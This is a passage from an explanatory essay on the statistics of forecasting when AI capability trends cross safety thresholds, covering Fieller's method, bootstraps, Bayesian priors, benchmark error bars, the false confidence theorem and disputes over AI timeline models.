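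The approximation is safe when the slope is steep enough relative to its standard error. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, tested several methods in simulations and recommends the delta method only if the standard error of the denominator, here the slope, is less than a third of its value. Case A easily meets this condition, but case B does not. Franz also recalculated the intervals in a published study whose denominator was barely distinguishable from zero. For one ratio, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method he applied gave a limit below 10.

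Forecasters take a similar shortcut when they report doubling times. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates the slopes of several AI trends and converts the two ends of each slope's confidence interval into doubling times. This works if both ends are positive. In case B the lower end is negative, and the ends convert to −7.4 years and two months. The values between these two numbers are the ones incompatible with the data. The data are compatible with a doubling time of more than two months or a halving time of more than 7.4 years.

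### Why no method can always give a finite range

A better formula can't solve this problem. Gleser and Hwang proved that, for a class of problems that includes finding where a fitted line reaches a given value, no confidence interval can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage above zero (*The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, 1987). Dufour extended the result (*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, 1997). A valid confidence set for the crossing date must have some chance of being infinitely long, whatever the true date is.

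The reason is easiest to see in case B. If the true gap is six doublings, a crossing 100 years away requires a slope of 0.06 doublings a year, and a crossing 1,000 years away requires 0.006. When the standard error of the slope is 1.6, the data would look almost the same under either slope. A method whose intervals include the true date 95% of the time must therefore include a date 1,000 years away almost as often when the true crossing is 100 years away. The same is true of 10,000 years and of every later date. If a method's intervals always end at a finite date, some date is so distant that they hardly ever reach it when the trend is almost flat. The method will almost always miss the true date if the crossing happens then.

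The delta method's coverage approaches zero as the true slope does. If the true slope in case B were 0.5 doublings a year, the crossing would be 12 years away, and the method's 95% intervals would contain it only about 57% of the time. With a true slope of 0.01, coverage would fall to about 9%. Fieller's method keeps 95% coverage at every slope by returning an infinite set more often as the true slope shrinks, up to 95% of the time when it is exactly zero.

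More data shrink the standard error for any particular trend, but they do not restore the guarantee, because at any sample size some slopes are too small to distinguish from noise. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that in closely related problems the minimum coverage is zero for any fixed sample size.

These theorems concern the worst case and give no reason to doubt the delta method in case A. They also don't apply if the forecaster can rule out very small slopes in advance, as *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) points out. Suppose she is sure the trend in case B rises by at least one doubling a year. The 95% interval for the gap goes up to 7.2 doublings, so the crossing is very unlikely to be more than 7.2 years away. But that limit depends on the minimum slope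 she assumes, and a minimum of half a doubling a year would raise it to 14.4 years. If she used a prior for the slope instead, the limit would similarly depend on the prior she chose.

### Redraws that never cross

Many forecasters use a bootstrap instead of a formula. Malo and colleagues resampled their AI systems 10,000 times, fitted a line each time and recorded when it crossed the threshold. For the work-month threshold, the middle 90% of the dates run from April 2027 to February 2028. Their trend is steep and well measured, so resamples with a flat trend are not a concern. The range leaves out uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks and from the choice of starting year. A line fitted to data from 2019 onward reaches a work-month in November 2028, nine months after the range ends.

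In a case like B, the result depends on how the forecaster treats redraws in which the trend is flat or falling. If the redraws follow the bell curves assumed above, about 3% have a negative slope, and their calculated crossing times are negative numbers that seem to refer to the past. If the forecaster counts these redraws as "never crosses", more than 2.5% of all redraws have no crossing date, so the 95% interval has no upper limit, which agrees with Fieller's. If she deletes them as errors, the interval gains an upper limit and runs from 0.94 to 13.7 years. Keeping the negative numbers is no better, since it gives a range from −5.5 to 13.4 years.

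Dufour explains that the theorem applies to any bootstrap that always returns a finite range. Franz recommends a version by the statistician Jiunn Hwang that bootstraps the pivot instead of the ratio. The forecaster replaces ±1.96 with limits taken from the redraws, then solves the same quadratic inequality, which can still give an infinite set. In Franz's simulations, this method did as well as Fieller's when samples were large enough. It has an advantage when the errors do not follow a bell curve.

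Deleting whole forecasts has a similar effect to deleting redraws. Forecasters might publish a date only when Fieller's interval is finite. If the true slope in case B is 0.5 doublings a year, about 6% of possible data sets give a finite interval, mostly those in which the trend looks far too steep by chance. About 40% of these finite intervals contain the true date. Franz warns that this kind of selection can, in general, make coverage arbitrarily low.

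Software can also hide the problem. The statistics program JMP uses Fieller's method to find when a line reaches a given value, but when the resulting set covers every possible value, JMP shows a Wald interval instead (*Inverse Prediction with Confidence Limits*, 2026). The delta method also produces Wald intervals, so a user with data like case C could see a finite range such as −6.2 to 10.2 years just when the data are least informative. A function for the programming language R, described in R Documentation's *fieller*, gives no limits unless the slope is distinguishable from zero. That suits case C, but it would omit the earliest date in case B.

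### Is an infinite answer a defect?

Hirschberg and Lye (2011), in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations*, say that researchers seldom use Fieller's method, even though it is better than the delta method. They think this is because people have no intuition for how it works or what its infinite intervals mean. When the method is used to date a threshold crossing, the 95% confidence interval can include every date, which a reader could reasonably take for an error.

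The "95%" is misleading in that case, because a set that contains every date can't be wrong. Müller and Norets proved that the finite intervals must then contain the true date less than 95% of the time. Franz mentions a proposal to state 100% confidence when the set is the whole line and 95% otherwise. This corrects the label on the infinite sets but still overstates the confidence in the finite ones.

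Dufour calls an infinite range "a natural outcome" when the data cannot identify the quantity of interest. That is true in case C, where giving a finite range would mean claiming knowledge that nobody has. In case B the range is infinite only toward later dates, so a planner can still say that the trend is unlikely to cross the threshold in the next 11 months, though the data do not set a latest date. The earliest date is often the more important one for deciding how soon safeguards must be ready.

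The upper limit also depends on the confidence level. In case B, the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 16 years. The upper limit increases with the confidence level and becomes infinite at about 94%. Reporting both the 90% interval and the level at which the upper limit becomes infinite is much clearer than reporting only that the 95% interval is infinite. The data are the same at every confidence level, and the evidence for a limit of 16 years was already weak.

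### The trend and the first system

All of these intervals are for the date when the trend line crosses the threshold. Developers and regulators usually want to know when the first system will cross it, which could be months earlier or later.

Capability scores jump when new systems are released, so a trend line can cross a threshold before any released system does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses two Anthropic systems scored on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored 152, and Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, scored 161. A straight line between them passes 153 on 12 February and 160 on 31 March, but the first released Anthropic system to cross a threshold at either score would have been Mythos, on 7 April.

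Individual systems also fall above or below the trend line, and one system above the threshold is enough to cross it. Suppose the trend rises by 3 doublings a year, a new leading system comes out every month, and systems scatter independently around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. There is then about a 50% chance that some system crosses the threshold at least two months before the trend does, and an 85% chance that one has crossed by the time the trend does. If systems come out only every six months, the delay between releases can matter more than the scatter. For example, if the nearest releases are three months before and three months after the trend crosses, there is an 82% chance that the first system crosses after the trend.

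A version of Fieller's method allows for this scatter by adding the variance of a single measurement's random error to the variance in the pivot. In *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, Fox (1991) used it to estimate an unknown temperature from one measurement of gasoline yield. The 95% interval ran from 133 to 212 degrees, and the true temperature was 190. JMP likewise offers separate limits for an average response and an individual one. Adding a scatter of 0.8 doublings to case A widens the interval from 1.4–3.1 years to 1.2–3.2 years. This is the range of dates when one ordinary system could be at the threshold, not the date when the first system reaches it. To estimate that date, a forecaster has to simulate releases, with assumptions about how many developers are at the frontier and how often they release systems.

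The choice of systems for the trend line also affects how far apart the two dates can be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates only from systems that were the best available at release. A line through these systems gives a date closer to the first crossing than a line through all systems would, but a new record can still be well above the line. When Malo and colleagues fitted a line only to leading systems released before February 2025, all eight later ones were above it, typically with 3.6 times the predicted horizon. Scatter alone would rarely put all eight on the same side, so the trend had probably become steeper.

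Both kinds of forecast also depend on which systems have been measured. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable systems. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it says that measurements can take a long time to publish after they are started. Its chart uses release dates, but developers have their systems for some time before release. If the danger begins when a developer can use a system internally, the threshold is crossed earlier than the chart shows.

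## Bayesian intervals: what the prior adds and how it can mislead

In case B, the gap is 6 doublings (standard error 0.6) and the slope is 3 doublings a year (standard error 1.6). Fieller's method gave no latest date for the crossing because the data are consistent with a nearly flat trend. A forecaster who has other reasons to think progress isn't flat can express them as a prior on the slope. She then gets a finite credible interval from the same data, but much of the information in it comes from the prior.

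### A prior on the rate of progress

Suppose the forecaster knows that ability on similar tests has usually doubled about twice a year. Her prior for the slope is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so she is 95% sure that the slope is between about 1 and 3.

To combine this prior with the data, she averages the two slopes, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4 and the data a weight of 1/1.6² ≈ 0.39. The posterior mean is

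(4 × 2 + 0.39 × 3) / (4 + 0.39) ≈ 2.09 doublings a year,

with a standard deviation of 1/√4.39 ≈ 0.48. She has no outside information about the gap, so it stays at 6 ± 0.6. Dividing the gap by the slope gives a 95% credible interval of 1.9 to 5.3 years.

A second forecaster thinks progress has recently sped up. His prior has the same standard deviation but a mean of 4, and his interval is 1.1 to 2.1 years. He gives the trend a 95% chance of crossing the threshold within two years, while the first forecaster gives it a 5% chance.

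The data can't settle this disagreement. The estimated slope of 3 is halfway between the two prior means, so it was equally probable under both. Even an estimate of 4 would have favoured his prior by only two to one. Someone who sees only "1.1 to 2.1 years (95%)" could easily take it for a measurement, although about ten elevenths of the information about the slope came from the prior. Anyone who publishes such an interval should therefore publish the prior with it.

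Better data would bring the two forecasters' intervals closer together. If the standard error of the slope were 0.5, as in case A, the intervals would be 1.7 to 3.5 years and 1.3 to 2.3 years. The prior still has a large influence in case B, but under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Haußmann and colleagues describe, that influence disappears as data accumulate, provided that the statistical model is right and meets some technical conditions.

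Until then, the forecasters can do a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other defensible priors and showing how much the answer changes. A reader who found the two priors equally believable could give each half the weight, which would produce an interval of 1.2 to 4.7 years. Some statisticians start with a set of priors and get a range of probabilities. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to AI systems and criticises earlier methods for being unable to use vague prior knowledge.

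### Default priors

A forecaster without strong opinions might prefer a prior that adds no information. Haußmann and colleagues describe several approaches. "Objective" priors follow standard rules meant to give the data as much influence as possible. Maximum-entropy priors add as little as possible to known facts, such as a quantity's range or average. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates the prior from the data.

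In case B, no default prior is neutral. A prior that makes all positive slopes equally likely gives an interval of 0.94 to 13.7 years, the same range a forecaster gets from a bootstrap after deleting every redraw with a falling trend.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster measures progress by slope or by doubling time. Suppose two forecasters agree only that the slope is between 0.5 and 12 doublings a year, or equivalently that the doubling time is between one month and two years. The first treats every slope in this range as equally likely and gets a median wait of 1.9 years, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 7.7 years. The second treats every doubling time as equally likely and gets a median of 4.6 years, with an interval of 1.3 to 12 years. Doubling times of more than a year make up about half of the second forecaster's range, but the matching slopes make up only 4% of the first's.

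Without the two-year limit, she would have no posterior, because the data don't rule out arbitrarily long doubling times and their combined weight would be infinite. She would again have the unbounded answer that the prior was supposed to remove.

A method that doesn't appear to use a prior can still contain one. Finding where a fitted line reaches a given value is called inverse regression. A common shortcut is to fit the line the other way round, predicting the date from the score, which always gives a finite answer. In *A Bayesian Look at Inverse Linear Regression* (1970), Bruce Hoadley showed that this shortcut is equivalent to a Bayesian calculation with a particular prior, centred on the middle of the existing data. That prior is reasonable for a chemist whose new sample probably resembles her old ones, but for a future crossing date it would be centred in the past. If the line explains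 half of the variation in the scores, the shortcut halves the estimated distance from the middle of the data to the crossing.

### Coherence and coverage

The two forecasters who disagree about the slope are both coherent, since each has followed Bayes' rule. If the statistical model is right and the prior describes what a forecaster believes, that forecaster is correct to give a 95% probability that the interval contains the true date. But coherence doesn't guarantee that such intervals will contain the true date 95% of the time.

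One way to check is by simulation. The forecaster picks a true gap and a true slope, generates many sets of data from them, computes the interval for each set and counts how many contain the true date. In this simple case, she can calculate the coverage directly. With a true gap of 6 doublings, it is:

| True slope (doublings a year) | True wait | Coverage with prior mean 2 | Coverage with prior mean 4 |
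|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 years | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 2 years | 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 8% | over 99% |

Fieller's sets would have 95% coverage in every row. The Bayesian intervals have higher coverage and are much shorter when the prior is about right, but they can miss the true value almost every time when the prior is wrong.

If the forecaster instead draws the true slopes from her own prior, coverage averages about 95%. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this prior-averaged coverage from coverage at each true value. The distinction matters for claims that a simulation has validated a Bayesian method. A simulation that draws the true values from the method's own prior can find mistakes in the code, but it can't show that the prior is wrong about the world. A more demanding check fixes the true values in advance and includes some that the forecaster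 considers unlikely.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

Priors cause much less trouble for success rates, which can only lie between 0% and 100%. For these rates, the usual non-Bayesian method often fails instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method's ± formula is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.

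If an AI system gets 19 of 20 benchmark questions right, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 85% to 105% for its success rate. If it gets all 20 right, the interval is 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty is left. A bootstrap has the same problem, because redrawing from 20 correct answers always produces 20 correct answers. With all 20 right, a Bayesian analysis that starts with every success rate equally likely gives an interval of 84% to 99.9%.

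Bowyer and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Intervals from the ± formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

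The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the true rates were drawn from the flat prior it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues instead used true rates bunched around particular values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though this soon improved with more questions. When the true rate is fixed at a single value, the Bayesian intervals can be too narrow. If a system succeeds 95% of the time and takes a 20-question test, a 95% interval covers the true rate about 64% of the time with the ± formula and about 92% with the Bayesian method.

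For a single success rate, this improvement doesn't require a prior. Wilson's interval, a frequentist method from 1927, performs about as well. The ± formula calculates the random variation from the observed rate, so the interval has zero width when that rate is 100%. Wilson's method calculates the variation from the unknown true rate and solves a quadratic to find the interval's endpoints, much as Fieller's method does.

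The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when the data are more complicated. Reading tests, for instance, often have several questions about each passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. In simulations of such tests, only a Bayesian method that allowed for this clustering had the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for small clustered tests.

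Evaluation software doesn't always make clear which kind of interval it reports. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a package that labels all its intervals "confidence intervals" for simplicity, although some are technically credible intervals. The package does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 results.

### Pooling results across benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a more ambitious Bayesian method. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is meant for expensive tests that may produce fewer than 20 results each. The paper notes that a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%, even if a capability threshold lies at 25%.

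HiBayES is a hierarchical method in which each benchmark has its own success rate. The rates for benchmarks in the same subject come from a shared bell curve, and the averages for different subjects come from another. The analyst puts priors on the centres and widths of these curves and fits all the levels together. This produces partial pooling, in which an extreme score on a few questions moves towards the scores on related benchmarks, while a score based on thousands of questions hardly moves.

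HiBayES estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 44% to 49% on 1,257 coding questions and 83% to 85% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars are much narrower, but the ones in their comparison extend only one standard error each way, or about 68% confidence. The usual 95% formula gives 44% to 50% on coding and 83% to 85% on reasoning, so with this much data the Bayesian method barely changes the intervals.

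The overall score depends heavily on how the two subjects are weighted. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES weights the subjects equally, which puts the overall score about halfway between them, in the mid-60s. If a threshold were set at 75%, the choice of weighting would determine whether the system had crossed it. The two figures measure different things, and neither interval includes the uncertainty about which one to measure.

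Luettgau and colleagues recommend "mildly informative" priors and advise analysts to check that results simulated from the prior look plausible. Some of their own priors seem stronger than that. Under the priors in a second example, comparing Claude with GPT-4o, a system's scores on two benchmarks from different subjects would typically differ by about five percentage points. Claude scored about 37% on a data-science benchmark and 77% on a reading one. Thousands of questions were enough to outweigh the prior. With 20 questions on each benchmark, the kind of small test the method is meant for, the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together.

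Their rule for declaring two systems equivalent, which applies when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, is also risky. Suppose one system completes 600 of 1,000 tasks, for an interval of 57% to 63%, and another completes 6 of 10, for an interval of 31% to 83%. Under this rule, the two are equivalent, though the second system could easily be much better or much worse. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a simpler Bayesian method, advises declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. That is safer but will miss many real differences. Calculating the posterior probability that one system is better than the other, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is more informative.

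A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the stability of HiBayES with that of ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On multi-step tasks for AI systems, HiBayES's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior can keep an estimate stable even when it is wrong. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to check whether ending a test early changes its conclusions, by comparing full runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs cut short.

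### When worse data make a risk look smaller

The strongest objection to using posterior probabilities for risk comes from satellite operators, who must decide whether to move a satellite when another object will pass close by. Many calculate a probability of collision from tracking data, but *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that this probability can fall when the tracking gets worse.

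Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 5 metres of each other, and the tracking data put them exactly on a collision course. If the tracking error has a standard deviation of *S* metres in each direction, the calculated probability of collision is

1 − exp(−5² / (2*S*²)).

With a tracking error of 5 metres, the highest collision probability the operator can calculate is 39%. This falls to 0.5% with an error of 50 metres and 0.005% with 500 metres, because the probability spreads over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size. Poor tracking doesn't make the satellites any safer. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal, yet with an error of only 50 metres the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide.

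Operators know that small collision probabilities matter, and a NASA group treats any above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that, for satellites heading for a direct hit, this threshold triggers an alarm 91% of the time when the tracking error is 50 metres and 65% when it is 100 metres. Above about 170 metres the alarm never goes off, because no tracking data could produce a probability that high. Lowering the threshold would only raise the tracking error at which this happens.

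Their false confidence theorem generalises the result. For almost any posterior in common use, and whatever the true value is, there is some false statement that will almost certainly get a high probability. The proof takes a tiny region around the true value. Because the posterior spreads its probability smoothly, it puts very little in that region, so the false statement that the true value lies outside it gets a probability close to one. For example, if an AI system's true success rate is 60%, the posterior from a flat prior and a test of 100 tasks will almost certainly give at least 98% probability to the false statement that the rate lies outside the range 59.9% to 60.1%.

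Only someone who already knew the answer would ask about that region. The theorem matters in practice when the dangerous region is small and fixed in advance, as it is for the satellites. An example in AI forecasting is the chance that a system crosses the threshold in the next three months. If the forecast is centred on that quarter and has a standard deviation of one year, the chance is about 10%. With a standard deviation of four years, it is 2.5%. A company that strengthens its safeguards only when the chance exceeds 5% could avoid doing so by making its forecast less precise. The chance that a system has crossed the threshold by the end of the quarter moves towards 50%, rather than zero, as the forecast gets vaguer.

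Balch and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a method should give a false statement 99% support, for instance, no more than 1% of the time. Confidence regions meet this standard because they don't have to divide all their support between a statement and its opposite. When the data are poor, they can give no support to either "collision" or "no collision". The operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position and acts whenever the two regions overlap. If the regions extend four standard deviations, at most 0.227% of close encounters would end in an undetected collision. Poor tracking does produce large regions and therefore many alarms, but operators can often shrink the regions by collecting more data before they decide.

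### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept the theorem and still defend the 0.5%. If the true distances at which satellites pass each other are spread evenly over the surrounding area, as the calculation assumes, then about 50 of every 10,000 encounters that appear to be direct hits with a tracking error of 50 metres will end in a collision. The 0.5% is therefore the correct collision rate for encounters that look like this one. Balch and colleagues' detection rates describe how often the alarm catches a real collision. Both matter, but the operator has to decide using the collision rate, because they don't know whether a collision is coming. Balch and colleagues themselves note that a posterior may count as an ordinary frequency when its prior matches real frequencies.

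A low probability also doesn't mean she should do nothing. If a collision costs a thousand times as much as a manoeuvre that would reliably prevent it, she should act whenever the chance is above 0.1%, and 0.5% is well above that. If the tracking is too poor for a small manoeuvre to help much, the same calculation can show that better tracking is worth paying for. Confidence methods have problems too, as the submersible example showed, and Balch and colleagues say their result doesn't answer this old Bayesian criticism.

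This reply works well for satellites because operators can check their priors against records of many past encounters. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so nobody can check whether the prior matches how often they happen. A low posterior risk may then reflect little more than vague evidence and a prior spread over many harmless possibilities. A useful safeguard is to calculate the highest risk that evidence of the same quality could have produced. For the satellites with 50-metre tracking, that maximum is 0.5%, so even a pair on a collision course would have been rated at least 99.5% safe, and such a rating is no reassurance. Likewise, if an evaluation would have put the risk below 1% even for a dangerous AI system, a result below 1% is not evidence that the system is safe.

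## When the shape of the trend is unknown

The two forecasters in case B disagreed about how steep the trend was, but both assumed it was a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Fieller's method, the delta method and the bootstrap rest on the same assumption when a forecaster uses them to estimate when the trend will cross a threshold. Their intervals show how uncertain the date is if the trend is a straight line, but they leave out the chance that it has another shape, which is often the larger source of error in a long extrapolation.

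A bend in the trend can be too small to notice in the data and still matter a lot later. Suppose growth is speeding up, so that after two years the time horizon is half a doubling above a straight line. Ordinary scatter between AI systems could easily hide that gap, but it grows with the square of the time, so after six years it is 4.5 doublings. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the straight line would take another 19 months to reach the same time horizon.

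### Four curves through the same results

Jonas Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, which started the dispute over 80% horizons, is mainly about this problem. Moss gave each AI system an ability score and assumed that a task's average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Under that assumption, if ability rises linearly over time, the time horizon grows exponentially. Moss fitted a straight line and three other curves to ability over time, and calculated when each would bring the 50% horizon to 125 years, which is one possible requirement for an AI system that can take over all of a company's coding.

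| Ability trend | What happens to the doubling time | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Stays the same | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power-law | Can shrink or grow | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | Keeps shrinking | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Grows until progress stops | Almost never reached | None |

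The mean dates for the linear and quadratic curves are 31 months apart, which is longer than the whole linear interval. Someone who saw only that interval would think a crossing before June 2031 very unlikely, but it is very likely under the quadratic curve. The saturating curve levels off so early that it almost never reaches even a one-month horizon.

The curves give such different dates because a 125-year horizon is at least 15 doublings beyond that of Claude Opus 4.5, while the whole increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was about six and a half doublings. For a one-month horizon, the mean dates from the three rising curves are only ten months apart.

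Moss compared the curves with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts each result when fitted to all the others. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between the curves. The score is good at detecting curves that fit past results poorly, but it is a much weaker test of forecasts. The fit still includes other results from the same period as the omitted one, so curves that diverge only in later years can predict it equally well.

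In the discussion of Moss's analysis, Kwa objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores differed by even less, at most about three points, which was too little to show which curve was best. Systems older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet also put a kink in the trend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve, which suggests that all four curves are too smooth. Moss saw little reason to go back that far and thought it was probably better to use only the newer data.

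Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so a 95% interval for it would mostly have restated the prior. The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss warns, because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

### Mixing two curves

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate date for each curve, as Moss did. A planner who needs a single probability can then average over the curves, giving each a weight that reflects how plausible she finds it. If *w* is the weight on the quadratic curve and the linear one gets the rest, then

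P(crossed by a date) = *w* × P(quadratic) + (1 − *w*) × P(linear).

Moss's limits and means are enough to approximate each posterior with a skewed bell curve. With this approximation, the quadratic trend gives about an 87% chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030, and the linear trend gives about 0.2%. Weighting the two trends equally gives 0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 0.2%, or about 44%.

| Weight on quadratic | Chance by the end of 2030 | Median date | 95% interval |
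|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | February 2030 | August 2028 to April 2033 |
| 50% | 44% | August 2031 | September 2028 to August 2033 |
| 20% | 18% | May 2032 | December 2028 to September 2033 |

The 95% interval barely changes between these rows because each curve has enough weight to set one end of it. But the chance of a crossing by the end of 2030 changes by a factor of four, so a planner who has to be ready by then would learn very little from the interval alone.

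The equal-weight median, August 2031, is also an unlikely crossing date under either curve. The linear curve gives about a 5% chance of a crossing before then, and the quadratic curve gives about a 6% chance of one after. The mixture peaks around late 2029 and again around mid-2032, and its median falls in the dip between them. Anyone who publishes the mixture should therefore also publish the separate curves and the weights.

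If the planner gives the saturating curve a 5% weight and that curve never reaches the threshold, 5% of her probability has no crossing date. Her 95% interval then has no upper limit, as happens with a bootstrap interval when too many redraws have a falling trend.

### Where the weights come from

In full Bayesian averaging, the analyst gives each curve a prior weight and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that curve. When several curves fit about equally well, the weights change little. Moss gives the example of someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and power-law curves, leaving none for the straight line.

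Other methods calculate weights from the fit alone. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses Akaike weights, which are higher for curves that fit closely and lower for curves with more adjustable numbers. For METR's 50% horizons, an exponential curve gets a weight of 0.55 and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, gets 0.45. The essay then redefines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed, and the hyperbolic curve's weight rises to 0.99.

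A weight of 0.99 is less decisive than it looks, because the calculation excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3 as unreliable outliers and, according to the essay, the weights are quite sensitive to such choices. The weights also compare only the curves on the list, so they would add up to one even if both curves were wrong.

Later results are a better test if the forecaster fixed the curves before seeing those results. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, gives about 11 hours by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview came out. METR's interval for an early version of Mythos was 8.5 to 55 hours, which is compatible with both that trend and much faster growth. METR's test had so few long tasks that the new result couldn't do much to show which curve was right.

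Some later evidence points towards slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The comparison covers only four months. The tasks were also messier than METR's, so it is stronger evidence that METR's trend doesn't apply to real work than that the trend itself has the wrong shape.

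### Data and judgement in timeline models

Timeline models try to predict when AI research will be automated. They combine a trend with assumptions about what drives it. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In December, the group replaced the calculations behind that scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company.

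The calculation starts from METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then allows for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI systems speeding up the research. Thousands of combinations of inputs could be consistent with what is known, so the group draws many at random and records the date each one produces. The required horizon is a judgement, unlike METR's horizons, which are measurements. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether a horizon of a month at 80% reliability is enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The group says that only some inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

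One of the guesses is the shape of the trend. The group prefers faster-than-exponential growth because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises a good objection to applying this argument to METR's measure. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so even a system better than any person could have a finite 50% horizon.

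If the horizon does go to infinity, the date depends on how much shorter each doubling time is than the last, which is very hard to measure. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, they take 80 months. Replacing Kokotajlo's faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one, with his other inputs unchanged, delays his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast is 2030.

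The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the calculation gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. His final 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The upper limit is 23 years later than the calculated 90th percentile, so much of the interval's width comes from his doubts about the calculation.

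He had reason for those doubts. In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal (2025) had criticized the original forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models* describes the faster-than-exponential curve as a main target of that critique. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the code. Lifland released an improved version of the forecast while titotal was finishing the critique, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

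The forecasters replied that their calculation was imperfect but the "least bad" available, and that publishing it let others criticise and build on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting curve must match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. Moss's results suggest that matching past data is a reasonable minimum requirement. A curve that doesn't match is suspect, but a match is weak support for a forecast date years away, since four very different curves matched.

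The group's own revision bears out part of the criticism. With middling inputs, one of the two *AI 2027* calculations had dated a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, to January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth and to September 2028 with exponential growth. The December calculation gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference from the earlier date:

| Change to the calculation | Approximate delay |
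|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI systems helping with research | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The first row includes a bug and a failure to account for software improvements becoming harder to find. Running the old code thousands of times with different inputs could not have revealed either problem, just as METR's bootstrap could not reveal the error in its curve-fitting. The forecasting group says that changes in the calculation moved its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

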